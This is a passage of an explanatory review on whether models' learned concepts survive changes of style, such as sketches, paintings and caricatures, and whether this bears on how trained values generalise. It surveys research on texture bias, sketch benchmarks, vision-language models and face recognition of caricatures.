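# Do learned concepts survive changes of style, and does that tell us whether trained values will generalise?

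## Concepts, styles of depiction and trained values

People recognise a dog in a photograph, a five-line sketch and a cartoon, although the images share few pixels. Vision models and language models can do some of this too, and researchers have spent years measuring how much. The companies that build language models rely on a related ability. They train a model to tell the truth or to protect people from harm using a limited set of conversations and documents, then release it for use in situations where these matters come up in forms absent from the training data. Whether a trained value survives a change of style is a question about conduct. It is easy to confuse with the perceptual question of whether a learned concept survives one, because a model has to recognise what is going on before it can apply any standard to it.

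A man walks off with the purse of a woman who has fallen in the street and hurt her leg. A model could be shown this event as a photograph taken from across the road, a line drawing without faces, or a cartoon in which the woman wears an enormous bandage. It could also be given text, such as a news item about a man who robbed an injured pedestrian, or a fable in which a fox finds a lame hen beside the path and trots away with her purse. Each of these is a *presentation*, meaning the form in which a situation reaches a model, including its wording, narrator, language, medium or task format. The drawing and the cartoon are also *renditions*, meaning non-photographic images of a thing.

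The model responds to the purse in four steps. It forms a *representation*, the pattern of internal activity that the input produces. It *recognises* what is happening, as shown by a correct answer to "What is the man doing?" It *judges* the event, for instance by answering that he acted wrongly. It *acts* on the judgement when, as a chat assistant, it declines to help the man unlock the phone he found in the purse. These verbs are shorthand for measurable outputs and imply nothing about inner experience.

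A model can fail to recognise an event, to judge it correctly or to act on that judgment. It might mistake the theft in the line drawing for a man helping a woman with her bag. It might describe the cartoon theft correctly but treat it as a harmless joke. Or it might condemn the fox's theft when asked to judge it, but still plan the fox's next robbery on request. A *readout* is the later computation that turns a representation into an answer or an action. A model can have a good readout for naming an event and a poor one for judging it, even when both use the same representation.

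Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), philosophers who test models, divide the middle of the chain more finely in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked models to pick out the morally relevant features of a story, weigh them, say why they matter, reach an overall judgement and name any missing information. They use the term moral sensitivity for the ability to find the relevant features in noisy, unfiltered material. In their example, which is close to the purse case, someone who comes upon an injured person in the street sees at once that the injury matters and that the day of the week does not. They object that most test stories "pre-highlight" the relevant features. The news item does this with the words "robbed" and "injured", whereas someone looking at the photograph has to notice the leg and work out whose purse it is. So moving from text to picture removes hints as well as changing the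 style.

One way to test sensitivity without an agreed answer key is to check for invariance. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that if two versions of a story have the same morally relevant structure, a competent model should list substantially the same features for both. The equivalent measure for judgement is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which a model's moral verdict changes when only the presentation changes. Both measures can miss consistent errors, since a model that approved of the theft in all five presentations would score perfectly. Kilov and colleagues deal with this by starting from earlier evidence that models do well on the plain versions. Both measures also require the morally relevant facts to stay fixed, which is hard to ensure when the style changes. For example, software that watches a street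 camera should raise an alarm at the real robbery but not at the cartoon held up to the lens, because the cartoon has no victim, even though its verdict on what the character did should be the same.

The wording of a test can also make it hard to tell recognition from judgement. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, a 2026 study of components inside language models, considers the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The prompt has moral content, calls for a normative judgement and contains the cue word "morally", so a component that shifts the model's answer could be responding to any of these.

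### Two kinds of abstraction

A *concept* is whatever lets a model treat varied inputs as cases of the same thing, and researchers measure it by the model's answers or internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, similarly defines a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across different instances or contexts. It adds that a concept need not match any category humans can name. So a pattern that responds to dogs in photographs and to nothing in drawings is still a concept, though a narrower one than "dog". A model that labels every dog photograph correctly may have learned either the narrower concept or the broader one.

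*Stylistic abstraction* is a change in how something is depicted that removes or distorts detail but leaves it recognisable to a person. Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine comprehension of sketch meaning at different levels of abstraction*, illustrate it with Picasso's *The Bull* (1945), a series of 11 lithographs, each more abstract than the last. To control the level of abstraction, they gave people 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw an object and had a sketching program use 4, 8, 16 or 32 strokes. Abstraction can also distort proportions without removing detail, as in a caricature that has as many lines as a careful portrait. *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication* (Fan, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) defines a related term, "visual abstraction", as the viewer's ability to perceive the correspondence between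 an object and a drawing of it.

*Taxonomic abstraction*, by contrast, means moving up a hierarchy of categories, from spaniel to dog to animal. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues described this hierarchy in 1976. As summarised in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025), their scheme has a middle or "basic" level (dog), which people use most often, between more specific subordinate categories and more general superordinate ones. The abstraction levels in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) are levels of this hierarchy, such as the broad category of animals, which includes both dogs and fish even though they look different.

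A concept's level of abstraction and the style in which it is depicted vary independently. A drawing of five lines can show something as specific as a spaniel, while a sharp photograph can illustrate the general concept "an animal". In the purse example, redrawing the photograph in outline changes the style but not the level of abstraction, since the event is still a man taking a purse. The fable changes more than the style, because a hen is not a stylised woman. To connect the two stories, a reader has to see both as cases of a more general concept, such as "robbing someone who cannot resist". A model that fails on the fable may therefore have no difficulty with changes of style.

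### What counts as a trained value

A *trained value* is a standard that developers try to teach a model to use when choosing between actions, and it is measured by the model's choices. This definition follows Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, who borrow from the psychologist Milton Rokeach the idea that values are standards that guide action and show most clearly when challenged. They therefore test values in conflict. Each scenario consists of a description *d*, a set *A* of two possible actions, and two values that recommend different actions. A value *V* is a function that takes the description and the set of actions and returns one action, *V*(*d*, *A*).

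Suppose the man with the purse tells an assistant what he has done and asks how to unlock the phone. Helping the user is a reason to explain, and protecting other people is a reason to refuse. Presentation enters through *d*. To test its effect, someone can describe the same request in flat prose, in slang, as a comic strip or as dialogue for the fox, keep the two actions constant, and check whether the assistant's choice changes.

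Let *d* be a presentation like those in a model's training and *d′* an unfamiliar presentation of the same situation, with the same morally relevant facts. *Concept transfer* has occurred if the model recognises in *d′* what it recognised in *d*. *Value transfer* has occurred if it also applies the trained value in *d′*, both in its verdict and in its choice of action. The question is whether concept transfer is evidence of value transfer, and how strong that evidence is. If recognition fails, value transfer is very unlikely, since a model that classifies a theft as a man helping with a bag will not judge it as theft. Successful recognition is less conclusive, because the readouts for judgement and action could still depend on the old style.

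### How models learn to see

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations, using adjustable numbers called weights that start out random. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce some measure of error, so the choice of measure largely determines what the network learns.

For an *image classifier*, the error is a wrong label. Developers collect pictures, pay people to sort them into a fixed list of categories, and adjust the weights until the network gives the right category the highest score. ImageNet, the best-known dataset, has 1.28 million training pictures and 1,000 categories. A classifier cannot label a picture "theft" if that category is not on its list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) object to this limit in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, because adding any other concept requires more labelled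 data.

Radford and colleagues' alternative, CLIP, learns from captions. They gathered 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet and trained two networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). A batch of *N* pairs gives *N* × *N* combinations of an image with a text, of which only *N* are genuine. Training raises the similarity between the vectors of the genuine pairs and lowers it for the other *N*² − *N*. Their batch size was 32,768, which gives more than a billion combinations per batch. To classify a new picture, the user writes candidate descriptions, such as "a dog" or "a man stealing a purse", and CLIP selects the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. The procedure does not restrict the images to photographs.

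A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how such a model is usually built. A visual encoder, often CLIP's, divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments it processes. The language model then processes image and text tokens as one sequence, and further training on image-text pairs teaches it to follow instructions about pictures. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) distinguishes two ways of training these models. In late fusion, the traditional method, developers add images to a language model that has already learned from text. In early fusion, which has recently become more popular, they mix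 images and text from the start. The difference could matter for values. If developers instil a value through text alone, it can affect how the model responds to the photograph of the theft only if the image tokens produce internal activity that the model handles much as it handles the words.

### How developers train values in

Language models learn in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, gives a typical order: pretraining, midtraining, fine-tuning on demonstrations, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. The pretrained model continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

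*Fine-tuning on demonstrations*, or supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token method on pairs of a prompt and a good response, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. A demonstration might pair the man's request about the phone with a polite refusal. *Preference training* uses two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on such comparisons, then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a reward model. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fine-tuning on demonstrations corrects the model token by token, while preference methods work on whole responses and also show the model what to avoid.

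In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers call rewards verifiable when a fixed rule sets the score, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct, but few moral questions have such a rule.

*Midtraining* continues pretraining on a chosen set of documents before fine-tuning. Its use for training values is recent. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains models on synthetic documents that discuss a developer's specification of how its model should behave, including the reasons behind it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots about AI systems choosing between good and bad actions. Such documents can explain why an AI system refused a request, whereas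 a demonstration gives the model a refusal to imitate.

Li and colleagues turned to documents because demonstrations don't settle which value is intended. In their toy example, a model learns from chats that express tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Those chats fit a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or a taste in cheese alone equally well. The refusal to help with the phone is ambiguous in the same way. It fits "protect people who cannot protect themselves", but also "refuse when the user admits to a crime" and "refuse when the word *stole* appears". These rules give the same result on the training conversations but different results on the comic strip, where nobody writes the word.

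### Looking inside a model

Researchers often cannot tell from behaviour alone which rule a model has learned, so they also examine its internal activity. A *layer* is one stage of the network's computation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer takes the current vector for each token, computes an update and adds it to that vector, so information from early layers remains available to later ones.

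A *feature* is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to a particular concept. The further the activity extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues require more than a correlation between the feature and the concept. Changing the feature should also change the behaviour that goes with the concept. They caution that even then, the direction may be only one of several ways the model encodes the concept.

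A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, for example to tell from one layer whether an image depicts a theft. If a probe trained only on photographs also works on drawings, that layer holds information about theft in a form common to both styles. The model may still not use that information when it answers.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to reconstruct a frozen model's saved activity from a large set of candidate features, without anyone specifying which concepts to look for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the autoencoder's central constraint, which allows only a few features to be active for any one input, helps keep each feature interpretable. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features it finds may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

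Researchers can check either case by *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a feature while the model runs and watching the output. In the purse example, a researcher could subtract a candidate "theft" feature while the model processes the cartoon. If the description and the verdict both change, both probably depend on that feature. If the description no longer mentions theft but the verdict is still that the man did wrong, the verdict depends at least partly on something else.

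## How well vision models recognise sketches, artworks and caricatures

We can directly test whether a model's concept of a dog extends beyond photographs by showing it dogs in other media. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet scored poorly on such tests for years. Researchers found in the late 2010s that this was partly because the classifiers relied more on texture than on shape to identify objects.

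### Texture and shape

Most image classifiers of that period were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over an image and combine the results layer by layer. Many researchers assumed that the layers combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption against the possibility that CNNs relied mainly on texture, such as fur or elephant skin. They gave the same images to four CNNs and to people in a laboratory, who saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 categories, such as cat, bottle or truck.

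People and networks both named almost every ordinary picture correctly, and removing the colour made little difference. Turning the objects into black silhouettes lowered the networks' accuracy much more than people's, and reducing the pictures to edge lines widened the gap further. This fits the texture explanation, but Geirhos and colleagues noted another. The networks had trained only on photographs, which have very different image statistics from edge drawings, so they might have failed on any image that unfamiliar, even if its texture was intact.

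The *cue-conflict test* separates the two explanations. Style-transfer software repaints one picture with the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat's outline covered in elephant skin. Such an image has colour and detail all over, as a photograph does, but its shape and its texture come from different objects. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these images from source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly, and told human participants that there was no right or wrong answer. When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks, so all four favoured texture.

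These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, which were common because both people and networks found many of the images hard. The test therefore measures which cue people and networks favour when their answer matches one of the two, and is little guide to how well they recognise the pictures.

To test whether the bias towards texture came from the network's design or its training, Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these restyled pictures classified by shape in 81% of the cue-conflict cases, so the same design can learn either strategy. A network trained on the original photographs had the right category among its top five predictions for only 16.4% of the restyled pictures, whereas one trained on the restyled pictures managed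 82.6% on photographs. However, the top prediction of the network trained on restyled pictures was right for only 60.18% of photographs, against 76.13% for the ordinary network. Training on both datasets and then fine-tuning on photographs eliminated this gap.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of a dog. Its five best guesses included the right category for 70.0% of ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of the repainted versions. A network can therefore score well on ImageNet while having learned very little about shape, which explains why the bias had gone unnoticed.

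### Large test sets of drawings

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images for testing how classifiers handle drawings. The set matches ImageNet's validation set in categories and size. The paper's motivating example is telling a tortoise from a sea turtle. A person might check whether the shell is domed or flat, but a classifier can do well on photographs by detecting sea in the background. A sketch of a turtle on a blank page removes that cue, along with colour and texture.

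Early scores on sketches were very low. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) compares how well AlexNet, a small CNN from 2012, recognises the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch after different kinds of training on ImageNet. Two AlexNets with ordinary training, from different research groups, got 10.28% and 12.04% of the sketches right. Wang and colleagues' method, which penalises the early layers if single patches are enough to predict the category, raised the score from 12.04% to 13.06%. Training on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures gave 17.62%, and the 2020 paper's own method, which distorts training images with random filters, raised the score from 10.28% to 18.09%. Guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1%, so some of what even the ordinary AlexNets learned from photographs helped them recognise sketches. But the best of the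 methods that make texture less useful during training still got more than four in five sketches wrong, so texture bias is unlikely to be the whole problem. Sketches also simplify and distort outlines, so a network that relies on shape can still fail.

Wang and colleagues also used PACS, an older and smaller dataset that contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same categories. The usual procedure is to train on three of these media and test on the fourth. AlexNet scored 87.7% when tested on photographs, 63.3% on paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54% on sketches. A variant of their patch penalty raised the sketch score to 64.1%, a much bigger gain than the method achieved on ImageNet-Sketch.

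ImageNet-R (the R stands for "renditions") covers a wider range of styles. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) describes how the dataset's 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet categories were collected. The researchers searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and paid workers to pick out the pictures that showed a lighthouse. They chose categories partly by how easy renditions were to find, which favoured strawberries over radiators, and partly to spare workers from having to tell drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers. These choices are sensible, but they mean that ImageNet-R tests models on things people like to draw, and drawings of those things are also the most likely to appear in training data from the web. Scores on it are not directly comparable with scores on ImageNet-Sketch, which keeps all 1,000 categories.

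### What happens as a sketch loses detail

Neither dataset controls how much detail a drawing contains, unlike the timed sketches described earlier, which people made in 4 to 32 seconds. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) turned those sketches into a benchmark that compares models with people sketch by sketch.

Mukherjee and colleagues had 5,563 people sketch 128 kinds of object, such as lions, banjos and cars. They used 16 photographs of each kind, showing 2,048 individual objects in total. Each participant saw a photograph with its label and had to draw something recognisable as that kind of thing, without adding background, arrows or text. The photograph served only as a reminder of what such objects look like. Removing blank canvases and other invalid entries left 89,797 sketches. Longer drawing times produced more strokes.

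A group of 1,709 people, about a third of whom had also drawn for the study, then labelled a subset of 8,192 sketches, one for each object at each time limit. They could type up to five guesses per sketch into a box that accepted any of 1,854 object names. For each model, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a simple readout to predict a sketch's label from the internal activity it produced near the end of the network. They tested 17 models, including ordinary ImageNet classifiers, networks trained without labels, and CLIP. Their earlier, shorter report covered 12.

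They scored the answers in three ways, pooling the 16 sketches of one kind of object at one time limit:

- *Accuracy* is the share of answers that give the intended label.
- *Entropy* measures how widely the answers spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that went to label *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and grows as answers scatter.
- *Semantic neighbour preference* runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the wrong answers are close in meaning to the right one, as "tiger" is to "lion". Answers spread evenly over all labels would score about 0.5.

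People's accuracy rose from 3.1% on four-second sketches to 8.2%, 13.9% and finally 19.9% on 32-second ones. The scoring probably explains much of why these figures are so low. Participants chose from 1,854 names, many of them close in meaning, and every guess counted, so someone who typed the right answer followed by two alternatives contributed one hit and two misses. The wrong answers were also far from random. As drawing time increased, semantic neighbour preference rose from 0.628 to 0.787 and entropy fell from 1.958 to 1.555.

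Models showed the same three trends. As sketches gained detail, the models' answers became more accurate, less scattered and, when wrong, closer in meaning to the correct one. Their raw accuracy is not comparable with people's because the readouts were trained on sketches of the 128 kinds and could answer only with one of those 128 labels. This training also limits what can be learned about style from SEVA. SEVA tests whether the network's representation of a sketch contains enough information for a new readout to name it. This is a weaker requirement than naming a sketch with a classifier trained only on photographs, which SEVA does not test.

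Comparing where models and people make mistakes is more informative. Mukherjee and colleagues checked whether a model's scores rose and fell with people's across types of sketch, for example whether both struggled with lions drawn in four seconds. On all three measures, they did to some degree. The models that best predicted which sketches people would recognise also best predicted which ones would leave people uncertain, and the earlier report had found that more accurate models made errors more like people's. CLIP was among both the most accurate and the most human-like models. But every model agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another. The models also hardly differed in how well their near misses matched people's, so whatever made CLIP better on the other measures did not noticeably help with this one.

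Comparing model errors with human errors helps show whether the sketch or the model is at fault. If people also misread a four-second sketch, it has probably lost the information needed to identify the object, and no model could be expected to recover it. If people read the sketch easily and a model does not, the problem is in the model. The remaining gap between people and models on SEVA suggests that a fair number of model errors are of this second kind.

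Mukherjee and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, asking another 1,481 people to label sketches made by CLIPasso, the program mentioned earlier. CLIPasso starts from a photograph and adjusts a fixed number of curves until CLIP's internal activity for the drawing is close to its activity for the photograph. People recognised CLIPasso's sketches about as well as human ones at each level of detail. They also gave the two kinds of sketch similar labels when there were many strokes, but the labels diverged when there were few. People and CLIP thus seem to preserve different information in very sparse sketches. However, the human sketches had a time limit and CLIPasso's had a stroke limit, so their levels of detail only roughly correspond.

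### Vision-language models and hand-drawn sketches

Vision-language models can answer free-form questions about a picture, so researchers can now test what a model can do with a sketch as well as whether it can name it. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) gave models a photograph and a hand-drawn sketch and asked how many instances of the sketched object were in the photograph. Only exact counts were marked correct. The photographs came from two collections and the sketches from four. Five of the models had the following accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the four sketch sets.

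| Model | Photographs mostly of one kind of object (PixMo-Count) | Photographs with about three kinds of object (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.6 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.5 | 17.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 30.3 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.7 | 4.6 |
| O3SLM-7B | 43.5 | 31.3 |

The COCO column is the better evidence about sketches. If a photograph contains only sheep, a model can count them without understanding the drawing. If the photograph also contains dogs and people, the model has to recognise which of them the drawing shows, and on COCO, where this is required, the scores of the general-purpose models fall by about half or more. Gupta and colleagues made O3SLM by training an existing vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, on combinations of sketches, photographs and instructions. O3SLM led with all four sets of sketches on COCO, but GPT-4o did better with two of them on PixMo-Count.

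Counting is hard even without sketches, so a low score may have little to do with the drawing. A second task helps separate the two difficulties. Gupta and colleagues asked models to locate an object in a photograph by giving the coordinates of a box around it. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 13.4% when the request named the object in words, but only 2.8% to 4.2%, depending on the set of sketches, when a sketch replaced the name. The model was therefore poor at locating objects in general, and much worse when given a sketch. After the sketch training, it scored 21.0% with words and 14.6% to 21.3% with sketches, so replacing the word with a sketch made much less difference.

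The pattern is similar for retrieval, where a model must find photographs of what a sketch shows. In a gallery of 100 photographs with five correct ones, a random first pick would be right 5% of the time. The smaller LLaVA-1.5's first pick was right 11% of the time, and the version of O3SLM built on it was right 65% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues held one set of sketches, TU-Berlin, out of training. On COCO photographs with TU-Berlin sketches, the smaller O3SLM counted correctly in 30.2% of cases, and the best of the other models in 18.4%. So what it had learned carried over to sketches by other people in another collection. But the model had already trained on sketches, so this is a modest change of style compared with going from photographs to drawings for the first time.

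GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, and newer models may do considerably better, but the way these models failed is likely to stay relevant for longer than their scores. Gupta and colleagues observe that models could often make some sense of a sketch when asked about it directly but could not use it to find or count anything. So a correct description of a drawing was poor evidence that the model could act on it, even in a task with no moral content.

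### Artistic style

All the tests so far have measured whether a model can recognise a thing despite its style, such as a guitar in a Cubist still life. Recognising the style itself, ideally whatever the picture shows, is a different ability. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so a high score for identifying styles is no evidence that a concept such as "theft" survives changes of style.

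Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) tested the second ability in *Does AI See like Art Historians?* They asked vision-language models to choose a work's style from five options, so guessing would score 20%. On early modern paintings, where the options were Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo and Romanticism, GPT-5 scored 69% and Qwen3 71%. The two models scored 74% and 73% on five modern styles, and 88% and 84% on architecture. When the options were five very different styles of painting, their scores rose to 90% and 93%. Older or weaker models did worse. LLaVA-1.5 scored 39% on the early modern paintings, mainly because it gave the same one or two answers nearly every time.

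Some of the errors on closely related styles may reflect debatable labels. Six art historians on the team classified 50 of the works, and they agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement) and about as much with the dataset's labels. Romanticism and Realism especially overlap. A model that scores 70% on such a test may not be far below a careful human's score, although Limpijankit and colleagues did not report human accuracy on the full set.

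They also investigated which parts of a picture contributed to the answer, and the art historians noticed that a model relied on subject matter to identify style more than they would. For example, it associated trees and forests with Romanticism. Romantic painters did paint a lot of forests, so the association improves the model's score, even though a painting's subject is not its style. This error is the reverse of texture bias, in which the ImageNet classifiers used the surface of a picture to guess its subject. In both cases the shortcut worked because of a correlation in the training data.

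### What a painting depicts and what it means

A model can recognise the objects in a painting and still be wrong about the scene. For *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (2025), Padó and Thomas, a computational linguist and an art historian, showed 38 artworks to three fairly small models with downloadable weights, one from the LLaVA family and two from the Qwen family. They asked eight questions about each work, including what kind of artwork it was, what it showed, what emotion it expressed, how the artist expressed that emotion, and whether it used symbols. They withheld the titles and judged the answers themselves.

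The models almost always identified the type of artwork correctly, and they mostly described the contents accurately, whether the work was a sculpture, a Seurat or a Van Gogh. Their answers about emotion were mostly right but less consistent. One Qwen model described a windswept landscape by Corot as peaceful but, when asked whether its emotion was positive or negative, answered negative because of the storm. Answers about symbols were the worst. The models tended to answer that a work contained a symbol, then give a facial expression or the colour scheme as an example. In Dürer's *Melencolia I*, where nearly every object is symbolic, the LLaVA model reported a halo that is not in the picture.

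The most instructive case is Delacroix's painting of Medea, which shows the mythical queen about to kill her children with a dagger. The larger Qwen model described a woman with a child in her arms and another playing beside her, and called it a tender moment of maternal love. It did not mention the dagger. The smaller Qwen model listed the dagger, the mother, the children and the cave, and noted the tension in the scene, but still concluded that the picture expressed tenderness and a mother's love.

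The larger model missed the object that determines the scene's meaning, while the smaller one described the object but ignored it when interpreting the scene. Padó and Thomas suggest that safety training may discourage the models from describing violence, but add that similar mistakes occur elsewhere. Their more general explanation is that the models fall back on what a combination of objects usually means, and a mother with two children usually means affection. If so, style was not the main obstacle, and a photograph of the same scene might well have produced the same answer.

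The study used only 38 works, three small models and two judges, which is too few to estimate how often this happens, and it did not include the largest commercial models. It does show that a model can accurately list what is in a picture and still give a badly wrong account of what is going on.

### Caricature

Sketches usually leave out detail, while caricatures exaggerate features and can keep fine detail. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Ouyang, Hospedales and colleagues, 2014) lists lost detail and distorted proportions as separate obstacles to matching faces across different kinds of image. Distortion is a problem because many methods compare two faces region by region, which works only if features such as the nose are in roughly the same place in both.

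Psychologists often describe caricature with a *face space*. Each face is a point in the space, given by a list of measurements, and the average face lies at the centre. A caricature starts from a person's face and moves it further from the average in the direction in which it already differs:

caricature = mean + *k*(face − mean), with *k* > 1

Suppose the average nose is 50 mm long and a woman's nose is 56 mm, or 6 mm longer. With *k* = 1.25, the nose in her caricature is 50 + 1.25 × 6 = 57.5 mm long, and with *k* = 2 it is 62 mm. If the average distance between the eyes is 63 mm and hers is 60 mm, the same values of *k* give 59.25 mm and 57 mm. A mouth of average width does not change. Setting *k* = 1 gives her real face, and values between 0 and 1 give an *anti-caricature*, a blander face closer to the average.

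The formula also suggests why exaggeration might make people easier to tell apart. If two faces *a* and *b* are caricatured with the same *k*, the mean cancels when one caricature is subtracted from the other, leaving a difference of *k*(*a* − *b*). The difference between the faces therefore grows by the same factor as each face's difference from the average. For example, suppose a man's nose is 53 mm long, 3 mm shorter than the woman's. With *k* = 1.25, his becomes 53.75 mm and hers 57.5 mm, a difference of 3.75 mm.

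This holds for the measurements, but a face-recognition network might not respond in the same way. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*. They took laser scans of 140 heads, expressed each one as a deviation from the average in three-dimensional shape and surface colouring, and multiplied the deviation by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25. They then rendered every version from five angles under two kinds of lighting, producing 7,000 realistic images. A network trained on more than five million ordinary photographs of faces compared these images in pairs and gave each pair a similarity score. A high score meant that the two images probably showed the same person.

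Hill and colleagues summarised the results by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random pair of images of the same person scores higher than a random pair of images of different people. Chance is 0.5. For this network, the AUC rose from 0.735 at a quarter of normal identity strength to 0.979 at half, 0.999 at three quarters and 1.000 for both the real faces and the caricatures. For a second network, trained on fewer photographs, it rose from 0.673 to 0.996 for real faces and 0.998 for caricatures.

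Caricature therefore did improve recognition, but only very slightly, because the networks were already nearly perfect on real faces. The steep improvement from the blandest faces upwards is more convincing, and so is the change in similarity scores. As *k* increased, the network's similarity scores for images of different people fell, while those for images of the same person stayed about the same. The network also rated a caricature as nearly equivalent to the real face it came from.

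Caricatures by artists give a very different result. For *WebCaricature*, Huo, Li and colleagues (2017) collected 6,042 caricatures and 5,974 photographs of 252 celebrities from the web. In one test, a system received a caricature and had to pick the right person from a gallery with one photograph for each of about 126 people. Their best method put the right person first 55.41% of the time and in the top ten 87.00% of the time. That is far better than guessing, which would be right less than 1% of the time, but face recognition on ordinary photographs had by then reached 99% on a standard test. Huo and colleagues also point out that people recognise caricatures without effort, and sometimes more easily than photographs.

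*CariMe* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2020) provides the most useful comparison, using the same collection with a stronger recognition network. It describes a system that turns photographs into caricatures by first warping the proportions and then changing the drawing style. To check that the results still looked like the right person, the researchers tested the network on images that had only been warped, and so were still photographs. They measured warping as the average distance that pixels moved. The network had to find each person in a gallery of 126 photographs.

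| Image to identify | Amount of warping | Right person ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | none | 94.80 |
| Photograph with slight warping | 3.19 | 94.06 |
| Photograph with moderate warping | 10.61 | 87.60 |
| Photograph with strong warping | 31.73 | 57.81 |
| Hand-drawn caricature | not measured | 60.87 |

A hand-drawn caricature changes both the medium and the proportions, so the drop in accuracy from 94.80% to 60.87% combines the two effects. The warped photographs change only the proportions. Slight warping barely reduced accuracy, but strong warping reduced it to about the level of the drawings, so distorted proportions alone can cause a loss that large. It is unclear whether they account for most of the drop for real caricatures, because Gu and colleagues did not measure how strongly the artists had exaggerated.

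The results for warped photographs also seem to contradict Hill and colleagues, whose exaggerated faces were, if anything, easier to identify. Several differences between the experiments probably explain this. An increase of 25% is mild for a caricature. Hill and colleagues' main measure compared caricatures with other caricatures made with the same *k*, whereas Gu and colleagues matched warped faces to unwarped ones. The direction of the exaggeration probably matters too. The face-space formula moves each face along its own line, so a long nose always gets longer. Gu and colleagues' system randomly picks a pattern of exaggeration learned from real caricatures and adapts it to the photograph, so it may well enlarge a chin that was not particularly large. Their comparison with other software supports this explanation, because it suggests that how far the pixels move matters less than whether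 they move in a way that suits the face. At roughly the same moderate amount of warping, 87.60% of people remained identifiable with CariMe, but only 60.97% with a program called AutoToon.

The change from photograph to drawing probably lowers accuracy even without exaggeration. Huo and colleagues took a network trained only on photographs and added a step that maps photographs and drawings into a common set of measurements, which raised accuracy from 49.89% to 55.41%. They attribute the gain to removing differences between the two media. Since the added step learned from real caricatures, it may also have corrected for some typical exaggerations. A cleaner test would use portrait drawings of the same celebrities with accurate proportions, so that only the medium differed from the photographs.

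## How much recognition depends on having seen the style in training

AlexNet was trained almost entirely on photographs, so nearly everything it recognised in ImageNet-Sketch must have carried over from them. CLIP scores much higher. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a CLIP model from OpenAI recognises 42.3% of the sketches, and a version trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, recognises 49.4%.

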